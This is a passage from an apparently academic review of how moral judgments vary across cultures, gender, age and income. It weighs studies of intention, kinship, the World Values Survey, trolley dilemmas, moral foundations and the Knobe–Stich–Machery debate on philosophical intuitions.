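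Motive and intention had similar effects, so Barrett and colleagues combined them. Across the ten societies, a deliberate or motivated act had about five times the odds of being judged one step more harshly on a five-point scale. But the effect differed greatly between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba or in Yasawa. It also differed between acts, with intention multiplying the odds by 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo.

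The societies disagreed most about theft and least about the food taboo. One might have expected the reverse, because Western participants in earlier studies had paid less attention to intention when judging violations of purity, which include breaking a food taboo. The societies also differed on whether it matters that a man who poisoned a well did so by accident. It mattered a great deal in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but little or not at all among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans.

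People in all ten societies did accept some excuses. In another set of stories, a man hits someone in self-defence, or because the person is blocking his way to a bucket he needs to put out a fire. Participants everywhere judged him much less harshly than a man who simply hits someone, and in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa they thought self-defence praiseworthy. In those two places, but not in Yasawa, insanity was a strong excuse, and so was mistaking a play fight for a real one and trying to break it up.

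In the story about differing moral beliefs, a man hits a weak person to toughen him up, and he thinks this is admirable although his community does not. Nobody excused him for having different beliefs. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a weak belief in objective moral truth may be close to universal. But participants may simply have expected the man to follow his community's rules, whatever they themselves thought about moral truth.

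People can understand intention and still ignore it in a verdict. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe how people in Madagascar respond to incest. They expect catastrophe to follow even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community is responsible for repairing the damage. Yet they understand the role of intention, including in cases of incest. Astuti and Bloch argue that they are considering both who is to blame and what would become of society if such things happened. Similarly, a Yasawan in Fiji who rates an accident harshly may be observing a norm, found in many Pacific societies, that discourages speculation about other people's reasons.

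Westerners also ignore intention in some settings. A driver in Los Angeles who did not realise he was speeding still gets a fine. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere sometimes judge by actions and outcomes alone, so a society might in principle judge every case this way. None of the ten societies did, since even the Yasawans accepted self-defence.

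The weight people give to mental states may also depend on the kind of judgment. Kupfer (2026) argues in *Mental states* that blame and punishment call for closer attention to mental states than praise does, because a person who punishes risks retaliation. Judgments of character also depend heavily on mental states, since people use these judgments to predict what someone will do next. Barrett and colleagues found no such divisions among their own questions, where ratings of badness, punishment and reputation rose and fell together, though all three concerned wrongdoing.

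In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, some of the same researchers found more agreement. They asked people in five small-scale and two large-scale societies about wrongs that happened long ago, far away or with the approval of a local authority. Overall, people condemned such acts less than recent, local and unauthorised ones.

### Kinship as an explanation

Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, propose that some societies judge accidents as harshly as deliberate harm because family ties organise more of people's lives there. In societies with intensive kinship, people may live in clans, own land jointly and marry their cousins. They have less choice of partners, so they gain less from working out who has good intentions. When one family harms another, a rule that demands compensation regardless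 of intent may also keep the peace between people who cannot avoid each other. Among the Albanians, for example, a man who accidentally shot a companion while examining a revolver escaped with a payment of 25 napoleons.

Curtin and colleagues scored the ten societies for kinship intensity on nine features, such as cousin marriage and the presence of clans, and reanalysed the original judgments. In societies with more intensive kinship, intention made less difference to judgments of theft, physical harm and poisoning. This pattern came mainly from judgments of accidents. People judged a deliberate blow about equally severely at every level of kinship intensity, but judged an accidental one more harshly where kinship was more intensive. Researchers who asked only about deliberate wrongs could easily overlook this difference.

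Ten societies are too few to establish the explanation, as Curtin and colleagues acknowledge, and some fit it poorly. People judged deliberate acts more harshly than accidents by 1.35 standard deviations in Los Angeles and by 0.078 in Yasawa, which has intensive kinship. But the gap was 0.85 among the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea, whose kinship is also among the most intensive in the sample. Curtin and colleagues describe the Sursurunga as judging the two kinds of act similarly, although 0.85 is a large difference by any usual standard.

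The Himba also fit poorly with the kinship explanation, which predicts that people with less intensive kinship attend more to intention. Their kinship is less intensive than that of the Yasawans or the Sursurunga, yet Barrett and colleagues found no significant effect of intention among them. The results for the Himba and the Sursurunga also weaken Curtin and colleagues' argument against schooling as a rival explanation, which is that the Yasawans and Sursurunga attend less to intention than the Hadza and Himba despite spending longer in school. Kinship may well matter, but it leaves a good deal unexplained.

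### Everyday wrongs

*Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* (Yazdanpanah, Soltani and colleagues, 2021) compared ratings from 25 staff at two hospitals in Tehran with published American ratings. The staff read 150 short accounts of ordinary life, such as lending money to a struggling musician, and rated each for harm, illegality, moral appropriateness and ten other qualities.

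The comparison used factor analysis, which groups ratings that rise and fall together. In both countries the ratings fell into three groups, which the researchers call norm violation, intention and social affect. When Iranians rated an act as harmful, they also tended to rate it as illegal and inappropriate, and so did Americans.

This similarity is in how people organise moral judgments, and their verdicts could still differ greatly. If Iranians had rated every lie two points worse than Americans did, the ratings would still have risen and fallen together, and the factor analysis would have come out the same. The team also removed four accounts in advance because an expert panel considered them incompatible with Iranian culture. That is a sensible way to adapt a questionnaire, but those four might have revealed the clearest disagreements. Given these limitations and a sample of 25 university-educated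 participants, the title overstates what the study can support.

In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) compared the moral judgments of 301 Chinese and 273 American participants, who imagined being the victim of 24 minor wrongs, such as someone interrupting an important meeting or eating more than a fair share of a meal. The wrongdoer was a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson. Chinese participants judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more strictly than Americans did, while Americans judged parents more strictly.

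Neither nationality was therefore meaningfully stricter overall, and a study that asked only about parents would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that asked only about bosses. Ding and colleagues attribute the pattern to culture, but the Americans were on average 44 years old and the Chinese 28, and judgments of parents may differ by age in either country. The paper also gives the same confidence interval for two different comparisons in two studies, one with a seven-point scale and the other with a hundred-point scale, which looks like a copying error and needs checking.

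### Homosexuality, divorce and abortion

The World Values Survey asks people directly whether certain behaviors are justifiable, and tries to recruit a representative sample of adults in each country. Its results are better evidence about whole populations than answers from website visitors, although it can still miss groups such as indigenous peoples.

Some countries differ greatly on these questions, as Hanel and colleagues' comparison of Pakistan and the Netherlands showed, and the differences have grown. The survey asked 40 questions about values in all seven of its waves between 1981 and 2022, and countries' answers moved further apart on 27 of them. The seven that diverged most were the justifiability of homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion, and the importance of obedience in children. On homosexuality, the standard deviation of the national averages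 grew by 141%.

Some countries whose average answers were once on the same side of the midpoint are now on opposite sides. On a scale where 0 means that divorce is never justifiable and 1 means that it always is, the first survey averages were 0.45 in Australia and 0.10 in Pakistan, both below the midpoint. In the latest results, Australia's average had risen to 0.74 and Pakistan's only to 0.15. Canada and Hong Kong show the same change on homosexuality. Around 2000, their averages were 0.49 and 0.29. Some twenty years later, both had become more tolerant, but Canada had changed faster, reaching 0.74 while Hong Kong reached 0.44.

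Part of the measured growth could come from the survey adding more varied countries over time, since far fewer countries participated in the 1980s than in later decades. But the added countries cannot explain all of it, because values also diverged between the 1990s and the 2000s among the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. Those 33 countries did not diverge significantly further between the 2000s and the 2010s. The added countries could affect the 141% figure more, because it compares the first wave directly with the last.

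Most of the change came from rich Western countries becoming more tolerant, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. This partly fits the theory that wealth makes people value personal freedom more. But Hong Kong and Canada had similar incomes per person in 2000 and both roughly doubled them by 2020, yet the gap between their attitudes to homosexuality grew by half. Geography has also become a better predictor of which countries hold similar values. Neighbouring countries have tended to converge even as the world as a whole has diverged.

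Comparing these gaps with those in the trolley cases requires a common measure. Yes-or-no answers can be converted to Cohen's *d* by assuming that people's underlying approval follows a bell curve and that they answer yes when it passes a threshold. The last column of the table gives the share of variance that nationality would explain in a sample with equal numbers of people from the two countries.

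| Question | Countries | Result | Approximate *d* | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch | Germany, China | 82%, 58% approve | 0.7 | 11% |
| Push the man | Vietnam, China | 66%, 32% approve | 0.9 | 16% |
| Obedience important in children | Pakistan, Australia | 49%, 18% agree | 0.9 | 17% |
| Homosexuality, abortion and similar behaviors justifiable | Netherlands, Pakistan | 6% overlap | 3.8 | 78% |

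The gap on sexual and family matters is far larger than any known gap on the trolley cases. Some of this comes from the measure. The last row averages answers to several questions, which reduces noise and makes the same gap look bigger. The assumption of bell curves is also doubtful where most people choose the end of the scale. But no plausible correction would bring 3.8 down to 0.9. Public controversies don't all produce larger gaps than dilemmas do, since Pakistan and Australia are about as far apart on children's obedience as Vietnam and China are on the footbridge case. The largest gaps concern sex, marriage and the ending of life.

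### Variation between and within countries

The table compares pairs of countries whose answers differ widely, so its shares overstate how much nationality matters in general. If China and Vietnam are the extremes on the footbridge dilemma, nationality would explain at most 16% of the variation in any group of countries, and much less in a worldwide sample, because most countries lie between the two. At least 84% of the variation would then be disagreement among people of the same nationality.

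Relational mobility may account for much of the remaining variation. Its correlation of 0.64 with national averages on the footbridge dilemma means that it accounts for about 41% of the variation in those averages. But differences between countries make up only a small part of the variation in individual answers, so knowing how easily people in a country make new friends would barely help predict a particular person's answer.

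In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?*, Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz (2011) studied more general values using three sets of surveys, the widest covering 67 countries. People rated the importance of values such as independence, helpfulness and tradition. There was more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and considerable disagreement within them. The main exception was conformity, which includes obedience and respect for rules. It came closest to being shared within countries and differing between them, which fits the divergence over obedience in children.

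The share of variation that lies between societies also depends on the question, even among the same people. Barrett and colleagues' published model figures imply that societies' general harshness accounts for about 15% of the variation in judgments of theft, violence, poisoning and taboo-breaking, leaving aside the effect of intention itself. Lasting differences between individuals in the same society account for about 11%. For the stories about excuses, the figures are about 4% for societies and 17% for individuals, while the excuse itself accounts for roughly a third. Whether the man in the story was defending himself mattered much more than where the participant lived. These estimates are rough, and the share for societies is probably higher because Barrett and colleagues chose ten societies that were unlike one another.

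Countries also differ in how much their own citizens agree with each other. In the World Values Survey, countries with more internal agreement tend to be further from the global norm. Swedes and Norwegians largely agree that divorce and abortion are justifiable, and people within Ghana and within China also broadly agree, though on different values. People in India and South Africa are more divided, which is partly why their national averages are closer to those of the rest of the world. A country's average can therefore fall near the middle of the scale even when few of its people hold a view near the middle.

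## Moral judgments by gender, age and income

Most moral disagreement is between people of the same nationality, and some of it may be related to gender, age or income. Of the three, psychologists have studied gender most thoroughly, usually with sacrificial dilemmas.

### Gender and sacrifice

Men are more willing than women to sacrifice one person to save several. Across the 40 studies that Friesdorf and colleagues reanalysed, the gap was *d* = 0.52, so a randomly chosen man would be more willing than a randomly chosen woman about 64% of the time. An ordinary dilemma can't show whether this is because men care more about saving the larger number or mind less about harming the one. *Beyond Trolleyology* gives the example of people with strong psychopathic traits. They are unusually willing to sacrifice one person, but probably because they care less about causing harm rather than more about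 everyone's welfare.

Friesdorf and colleagues separated the two motives with process dissociation, a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski had adapted from memory research. It uses two versions of each dilemma, one in which the motives conflict and one in which they agree. In an example from Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch's *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (2020), a mother carrying a child falls in front of a car that can't stop in time, and the driver can avoid them only by swerving into an old lady. Concern for outcomes favours swerving, while reluctance to harm opposes it. In the other version, a group of children replaces the old lady, and both motives oppose swerving.

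The method assumes that concern for outcomes settles a person's answer with some probability, U. When it doesn't, reluctance to harm settles the answer with probability D. When neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

- When the motives agree, the probability of rejecting the harm is U + (1 − U) × D.
- When the motives conflict, the probability of rejecting the harm is (1 − U) × D.

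The difference between these probabilities is U. Dividing the probability for the conflicting version by 1 − U then gives D.

Suppose Ann and Beth each answer ten dilemmas in both versions, and each rejects the harm in five of the conflicting ones. Where the motives agree, Ann rejects it in nine, which gives her a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.83. Beth rejects it in only six, so her U is 0.1 and her D is 0.56. In an ordinary study, the two women would look alike because they accept the same number of sacrifices. But Beth accepts harm almost as readily when it does no good, so concern for the greater number has little influence on her choices.

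Women were more reluctant to harm than men (D, *d* = 0.57), and men were only slightly more concerned with outcomes (U, *d* = 0.10). Friesdorf and colleagues conclude that the sexes differ in their emotional responses to harm and not in their reasoning about outcomes. The small gap in U is good evidence that women weigh the number of lives nearly as heavily as men do. The claim about emotion is less secure because it depends on whether D measures emotion.

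Some experiments support this view. According to Ludwig and colleagues, Conway and Gawronski raised D but not U by inducing empathy, and lowered U but not D by giving participants a second mental task. But Ludwig and colleagues note that D can also reflect deliberate thought about moral principles. Some women may therefore reject a sacrifice on principle, without feeling more strongly than men do. In their own experiments, Ludwig and colleagues expected using someone as a means to affect only reluctance to harm, but it also lowered U. Researchers who pooled dozens of experiments on distraction, time pressure and similar manipulations found no significant overall effect on sacrificial judgments.

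Process dissociation also can't distinguish reluctance to harm from reluctance to intervene, because causing harm in these dilemmas always requires action. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a newer method, the CNI model, which adds cases where a moral norm requires action. In one, an infected student will die unless a hospital director takes her out of quarantine for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. Someone who would leave her there, and would also refuse to push a man off a footbridge, may prefer to do nothing. Part of the 0.57 gap could therefore come from a difference in how willing men and women are to intervene.

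Whether the gap puts most men and most women on opposite sides depends on the case. In Awad and colleagues' data, 81% of people endorsed flipping the switch and 51% endorsed pushing the man. If *d* were 0.52 in both cases and half the sample were men, about 88% of men and 74% of women would endorse flipping the switch, while about 61% of men and 41% of women would endorse pushing the man. The real gaps are probably smaller, because 0.52 describes people's combined answers to many dilemmas, which are less noisy than their answers to a single one.

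### A study that both sides cite

In 2010 Konika Banerjee, Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser published a web study of 8,778 people. Its title calls intuitive moral judgments robust across variation in gender, education, politics and religion. Yet Stich and Machery list it among studies that report demographic differences, citing a difference by gender.

Both descriptions can be accurate. If half of the 8,778 participants were women, a gap of only *d* = 0.04 would be statistically significant, even though the answers of men and women would overlap by 98%. Banerjee and her colleagues found some significant differences but considered them too small to matter. Stich and Machery's list gives the number of participants in each study but not the size of the difference. It therefore doesn't show that Banerjee's differences were smaller than the gap of about half a standard deviation that Friesdorf and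 colleagues found. The list is good evidence that groups sometimes differ, but it can't show whether the differences are large enough to matter.

It is less clear why some studies find a much larger gender gap than others. Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser (2016), in *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, report that earlier web studies found virtually no effect of gender on judgments of harm. Yet with similar web dilemmas, they found a gap of *d* = 0.49 between Western men and women. One reason is that they averaged each person's answers to 30 dilemmas. Their published reliability figures imply that the gap on a typical single dilemma would be about 0.33, which is still not negligible, so averaging can't be the whole explanation. The choice of dilemmas and the decision to count only people who finished all of them may also matter.

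### Gender and moral foundations

Few moral questions involve sacrificing one person to save five. Moral foundations theory holds that people judge by several partly separate concerns, including care for those who suffer, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and bodily or spiritual purity. Researchers measure these concerns with questionnaires.

Mohammad Atari and two colleagues used one of these questionnaires in 2020 to compare men and women in 67 countries. Women scored higher on care, fairness and purity, but men and women differed little on loyalty and authority. Zakharin and Bates (2026), in *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, list the gaps as 0.45 for care, 0.20 for purity and 0.17 for fairness. In a second international sample of 11,969 people, the gap on care was 0.27. Zakharin and Bates do not say what units these figures are in, so they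 may not be precisely comparable with the values of *d* above.

Although the first sample included people from 67 countries, about three quarters of its 348,660 participants were from the United States. All of the participants had chosen to visit a website about morality.

Atari and his colleagues found that the gaps between men and women were larger in individualistic countries and in countries with more gender equality. This is surprising if the differences come from unequal roles, because they should then shrink as men's and women's lives become more similar. Perhaps people express their own inclinations more freely where fewer expectations constrain them. Or the pattern may come from the questionnaire, because women asked how much they care about suffering may compare themselves with other women in some countries and with everyone in others. The correlation doesn't show which explanation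 is right, since countries with more gender equality also tend to be richer and more individualistic.

The gap on care also appears outside such countries. In *Accuracy of consensual stereotypes in moral foundations*, Niazi, Inam and Akhtar (2020) surveyed 300 people in Pakistan, most of them at universities, and found that women scored significantly higher than men on concern about harm.

Zakharin and Bates used a revised questionnaire with 830 Americans and 1,659 Britons. The questionnaire divides fairness into equality, the view that people should have similar outcomes, and proportionality, the view that rewards should follow effort or contribution. In both countries, women scored higher on care and equality, and men scored higher on proportionality, loyalty and authority. The gender gap on purity seen with the older questionnaire disappeared. They suggest that gap arose because the older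 questionnaire included questions about disgust, to which women are more sensitive.

The gap on care was equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.3, if Zakharin and Bates standardised their measures in the usual way. Both sexes scored near the top of the scale, so they differed only in degree. But they may differ in which of two competing concerns they put first. The published averages imply that American women rate equality slightly above authority (about 3.1 against 2.9 out of 5), while American men rate authority above equality (3.1 against 2.7). British men and women both put authority first.

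### Age and generation

Older people tend to be less willing to sacrifice one person for several. Simon McNair and colleagues reported in 2019 that older adults are more deontological than younger ones, meaning more inclined to judge an act by moral rules rather than by its results. Ivar Hannikainen, Edouard Machery and Fiery Cushman found a similar pattern among 4,134 people in 2018.

A survey done in a single year can't show whether older and younger people judge differently because people change as they age or because generations differ. In a 2018 survey, the 70-year-olds were born around 1948 and the 20-year-olds around 1998. The 70-year-olds have lived longer, but they also grew up in a more religious and less permissive world. Recruiting more people doesn't help, because everyone of the same age in the survey belongs to the same generation.

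Hannikainen and his colleagues therefore tried two other designs. In one, they asked the same people to judge several dilemmas again after eight years, and found no overall change. In the other, they compared samples of similar age from different years, with 9,337 people in total. The more recent sample was more accepting of sacrifice. They concluded that newer generations accept sacrifice more readily, and that people do not become less accepting as they age.

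This conclusion is reasonable, but all three results could also occur if birth year had no effect. Suppose people become one point less accepting of sacrifice with each year of age, while each calendar year makes people of every age one point more accepting. The group that answered twice would show no change, because the two effects would cancel out. Today's 30-year-olds would be more accepting than the 30-year-olds of eight years ago, and in any single year, old people would be less accepting than young people.

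No study design can fully rule this out, because a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth. The generational explanation is still more plausible because it requires only one trend, while the alternative requires two that happen to cancel out.

Zakharin and Bates also cite a meta-analysis of 239 samples, with 492,298 participants, in which every moral foundation became slightly more important with age. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.08, so age accounted for less than 1% of the variation in each foundation.

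Age made more difference in their own data. They combined loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality into a single "binding" score, and estimate that an 80-year-old would score 0.78 standard deviations higher than an 18-year-old. They suggest that this gap helps explain conflict between generations. But comparing the youngest and oldest adults can make a weak relationship look strong, and age accounted for only about 7% of the variation in binding scores in the United States and 2% in Britain. The participants were also about 40 on average and few can have been near 80, so the estimate assumes that the trend among younger people continues in a straight line into old age.

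Older and younger people may still lean in opposite directions on some questions. Concern for authority rose with age and concern for equality fell, while concern for care hardly changed. The table shows scores out of 5, inferred from the published figures.

| Country | Age | Equality | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| United States | 70 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Britain | 20 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
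| Britain | 70 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

In both countries, 20-year-olds put equality first and 70-year-olds put authority first. The exact age at which the order changes means little, because it depends on how strongly the questionnaire's statements about each are worded. But a young panel and an old one could well give opposite answers to a moral question that requires choosing between deferring to authority and treating people equally.

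### Culture, gender and age in one study

Separate studies of gender, age and culture use different questions and participants, so it is hard to tell which factor matters most. Arutyunova and colleagues compared all three using the same dilemmas. Their 659 participants (327 Russians and 332 people from Western English-speaking countries) each rated 30 sacrifices on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

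Men and women in both cultures tended to judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction, harm used as a means more severely than harm as a side effect, and harm through physical contact more severely than harm without it. The overall pattern was clear, though not every pair of dilemmas produced a significant difference. Earlier experiments that Arutyunova and colleagues cite found that children of four or five already distinguish means from side effects, and harm through physical contact from harm without it. Gender and age, like nationality, seem to affect how much sacrifice people accept more than which kinds of sacrifice they find worst.

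The average ratings show how the groups differed.

| Sample | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 3.98 | 3.72 |
| Western | 4.44 | 3.89 |

Western participants were more accepting than Russian participants among both men (*d* = 0.35) and women (*d* = 0.18). Because the gap was significant only among men, Arutyunova and colleagues conclude that culture affects men but not women. The data don't support that conclusion, because the researchers' own test of whether the gap depends on gender was not significant (p = 0.14). The effect of culture may well be smaller among women, but this study can't show that it is.

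The cultural gap was 0.38 with men and women combined, larger than the gap among men alone or among women alone. This is because women made up 73% of the Russian sample but only 42% of the Western one, so comparing Russians with Westerners was partly comparing women with men.

The largest age difference in this study was in Russia, where participants aged 16 to 19 rated sacrifices 0.79 points higher than those aged 45 to 69 (*d* of about 0.7). This gap was larger than those for gender or culture. Age may have mattered little in the Western sample, where its correlation with acceptance was close to zero (−0.04), though a test for a trend across age groups was significant.

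Culture, gender and age group together explained 12% of the variation in people's average ratings. The other 88% was disagreement among people of the same culture, gender and age group.

### Income and class

The best-known study of class concerns acts that offend people without hurting anyone. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias described such acts to 360 adults and children of high and low socioeconomic status in Brazil and the United States. In one story, a car kills a family's dog and the family cooks and eats it. Students at elite universities treated these acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought them morally wrong.

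This is a difference in direction, because one group sees a moral wrong where another sees none. It isn't clear that wealth explains it. Students at elite universities have wealthier parents than most people, but they also have more education, and they may have learned in class to ask who was harmed before condemning anything.

In 2013, Stéphane Côté, Paul Piff and Robb Willer found that people of higher social class were more willing to harm one person to benefit several when the choice clashed with a strong gut feeling. They attributed this to lower empathy. If they are right, the class difference resembles the gender difference in Friesdorf and colleagues' account, since in both cases one group is more willing to sacrifice a person because it is less reluctant to cause harm.

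The two findings are fairly consistent, since in both, people of lower status hold more firmly to moral rules. But neither shows that income causes this, because richer and poorer people also differ in schooling, work and often religion. To isolate the effect of income, researchers could follow people whose income changes for reasons outside their control, such as lottery winners.

### Inequality and harsh judgment

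If people in unequal countries judge more harshly, this doesn't mean that a person's income affects how harshly they judge. Everyone in an unequal country might judge more harshly, whatever they earn.

For *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization*, Kirkland, Van Lange and colleagues (2024) asked about 6,000 participants in 41 locations, all from university samples, to rate how wrong various acts were. The acts included a boy placing a thumbtack on another student's chair and a teenage girl ignoring her parents' curfew. The researchers measured each country's inequality with the Gini index, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (the greatest possible inequality), and asked participants to rate their own social status.

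People in more unequal countries judged more harshly. Judgments were 0.20 standard deviations harsher for each standard deviation increase in inequality, but only 0.03 standard deviations more lenient for each standard deviation increase in a person's own status. The two measures were almost unrelated (*r* = −0.03), so status does not explain the effect of inequality. A rich student in a very unequal country would probably judge the girl who ignores her curfew more harshly than a poor student in an equal one.

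Kirkland and colleagues also asked people how unequal they thought their country was. Within a country, those who perceived more inequality judged slightly more harshly, by 0.04 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that perceiving inequality causes harsher judgment, because people who readily condemn others may also notice more unfairness. The researchers argue that their comparison between countries makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, which seems right. But the study covered only 41 locations, and although it controlled for national income, religiosity and political views, unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways that it could not control for.

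Kirkland and colleagues propose that inequality makes people feel that society is falling apart, and that people respond by insisting on moral rules. Participants who thought society was falling apart judged more harshly, but the correlation was small (*r* = 0.16). The researchers acknowledge that the statistical test of their full explanation was barely significant.

They also overstate their results when they describe the effect as extending across many kinds of wrong. Judgments of harm, such as those in the thumbtack case, had no significant relationship with any of their measures of inequality. But judgments about authority were significantly harsher both in countries with more inequality and in countries where people perceived more of it.

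A second study, of American cities from 2012 to 2020, found that tweets contained 6.5% more moral words, such as "respect" and "disgust", where the Gini index was 0.1 higher. Inequality in one year also predicted moral language in the next, which is some evidence that inequality comes first. But people can use moral words to condemn, praise or discuss, so a count of them is weak evidence of how harshly they judge.

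Gender mattered more than status in the study of 41 locations. With other characteristics held constant, women judged more harshly than men by 0.29 standard deviations, twice the difference in the raw averages. Men and women condemned the same acts, so the difference was one of degree.

### Comparing the sizes

The table lists the main estimates. The last four rows are in standard deviations of the ratings or scores. The figures for status and inequality are effects of a one-standard-deviation difference in status or inequality, so they are not directly comparable with gaps between two groups.

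| Characteristic | What the researchers measured | Size | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Willingness to sacrifice, 40 studies | *d* = 0.52, men higher | Degree, but majorities may split on close cases |
| Gender | Reluctance to harm, same studies | *d* = 0.57, women higher | Degree |
| Gender | Concern for outcomes, same studies | *d* = 0.10, men higher | Degree |
| Gender | Acceptance of 30 sacrifices | *d* = 0.24 in Russia, 0.49 in the West, men higher | Degree |
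| Age | Acceptance of 30 sacrifices, Russians aged 16–19 and 45–69 | *d* of about 0.7, younger higher | Degree |
| Age | Binding concerns, ages 18 and 80 | 0.78, older higher | Direction where authority competes with equality |
| Gender | Harshness, 41 locations | 0.29, women harsher | Degree |
| Own social status | Harshness, 41 locations | 0.03, lower status harsher | Degree |
| Country's inequality | Harshness, 41 locations | 0.20, more unequal harsher | Degree |

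The evidence on gender is the strongest, though much of it concerns dilemmas that few people will face. The evidence on age comes mainly from Western countries and Russia, and the Russian result is based on only 27 people in the oldest group.

There is much less evidence on income. Haidt and his colleagues compared social classes, and Kirkland and colleagues asked people where they thought they stood in society rather than what they earned. Kirkland's participants also came from universities, where people differ less in schooling, and probably in wealth, than the public does. The figure of 0.03 may therefore be small because the sample left out most of the people whose judgments would have differed.

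## Whether moral judgments vary more than epistemic intuitions

The gap between Pakistan and the Netherlands on homosexuality, abortion and similar behaviors is several times larger than any gap in the studies of knowledge. But most moral gaps are far smaller, and the moral and epistemic figures come from different studies with different participants. The main dispute about how much such judgments vary, in which Joshua Knobe disagrees with Stephen Stich and Edouard Machery, concerns philosophical intuitions of every kind, so it bears only indirectly on whether moral judgments vary more than epistemic ones.

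### Thirty studies against a hundred

Knobe argued in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019) that people from different groups have much the same intuitions. He cited 30 studies with 12,696 participants. In most of them, either a pattern first found in one group turned up in another, or a reported difference disappeared when researchers repeated the experiment.

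Few of the studies on Knobe's list had participants judge whether an act was right or wrong. The few that did were a study of children's responses to trolley problems and replications of experiments on gender. The studies that compared cultures mostly concerned knowledge, free will, the self and whether morality is objective. They also covered moral responsibility, where Knobe reported a difference. His list therefore provides little evidence about whether moral judgments vary between cultures.

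Stich and Machery replied with a list of 100 studies that do report differences, and accused Knobe of cherry-picking. They started with studies they knew, asked colleagues for more, and stopped at 100. The table counts the entries by the type of intuition Stich and Machery assigned. Two of the moral entries also belong to another type.

| Type of intuition | All entries | Excluding those based only on personality, thinking style, training and the like |
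|---|---|---|
| Moral | 50 | 33 |
| Epistemic | 12 | 8 |
| What names refer to | 12 | 12 |
| Whether a side effect is intentional | 10 | 2 |
| Other | 16 | 11 |

The last column is needed because Stich and Machery count personality and thinking style as demographic. This suits their purpose, since any such influence might give philosophers a reason to distrust their intuitions. But even if people with psychopathic traits judge dilemmas unusually, countries or age groups may not differ. Knobe accepts that personality matters and that philosophers' intuitions often differ from other people's. Race is missing from the list because Stich and Machery knew of no studies of racial differences in philosophical intuitions.

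The list has about four moral studies for every epistemic one, with or without the excluded entries. The ratio doesn't show that moral judgments vary more, because the list leaves out every study that looked for a difference and found none. If researchers had run 400 moral studies and 96 epistemic ones, for example, one in eight of each kind would have reported a difference.

The entries also differ greatly in sample size. One of the moral studies is the Moral Machine, which had over 39 million participants by Stich and Machery's count. Five others come from a single paper on Maya morality, with about 30 participants in each experiment. One of the 12 epistemic entries, Kim and Yuan's replication of the story about Bob and the car, has "no cross-cultural differences" in its title. Stich and Machery leave out effect sizes because the original papers don't always calculate them.

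Stich and Machery make a good point about replication. The failed replications that Knobe cites all concern experiments from two papers, which attracted scrutiny because they challenged the use of intuitions in philosophy. Stich and Machery knew of no attempt to repeat the cross-cultural and developmental studies on Knobe's list, and some of those might also fail to replicate. But a study that finds an American pattern in Korea has already replicated that pattern, though it isn't evidence that the pattern is equally strong in both countries.

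### Men and women on both kinds of case

Replications by Toni Adleberg and colleagues offer a more direct comparison because they included both moral and epistemic cases. Knobe (2021) reports in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* that the team tested 14 cases in which philosophers had suspected a gender difference and found a difference in only one. In that case, which was epistemic, participants judged whether someone knows that he isn't a disembodied brain in a virtual world. The published test implies a *d* of about 0.5, if roughly 130 people answered. Keith DeRose later put a similar question to 720 people and found a gap of roughly 0.3.

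Men and women did not differ on the Plank of Carneades, a moral case in which a shipwrecked sailor pushes another off a floating plank to save himself. But a sample of 130 is too small for these results to show that gender affects judgments of knowledge more than moral ones. Arutyunova and colleagues' data imply a gender gap of about 0.33 on a typical single dilemma, and a study of this size would miss such a gap about half the time.

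The evidence that age affects judgments of knowledge has weakened. When Busch and colleagues retested the fake-barn case, participants disagreed about whether the man knows he is looking at a barn, but older and younger people were divided in the same way.

### Shared patterns and shared disagreement

Knobe replies that many of the studies on Stich and Machery's list show how much the groups have in common, as well as how they differ. Florian Cova and colleagues, for example, asked over 2,000 people in 19 countries about a disagreement over whether something is beautiful. Regions differed in how many people said that one side must be correct, but this was the least popular answer in all of them.

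Groups can also be similarly divided on a question. Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and asked participants whether someone in it could have free will. When Knobe reanalysed the data, he found that 47% said yes and 53% said no, so around half were wrong if the question has one right answer. The split did not differ significantly between world regions.

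Knobe's claim that intuitions are "surprisingly" alike is hard to test, because surprise depends on what someone expected. He says he would have predicted large differences in every case he reviews. Someone who expected small differences could accept the same results without being surprised.

Several large international studies by overlapping teams, including Machery and Stich, allow a slightly better comparison between topics. Stich and Machery list cultural differences in their results on beauty, free will and whether an object stays the same when its parts are replaced. They list none for the Gettier study, and the study of stakes found almost no effect anywhere. Judgments about knowledge therefore seem to vary unusually little across cultures for a philosophical topic. But none of these studies asked people whether an act was wrong, so they can't show that moral judgments vary more than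 judgments about knowledge.

### What parents teach

Knobe hypothesizes that cultures differ more on morality than on questions that nobody discusses. He reasons that parents often talk to their children about morality and religion, and so pass on their culture's views, but hardly ever tell them what to think about Gettier cases.

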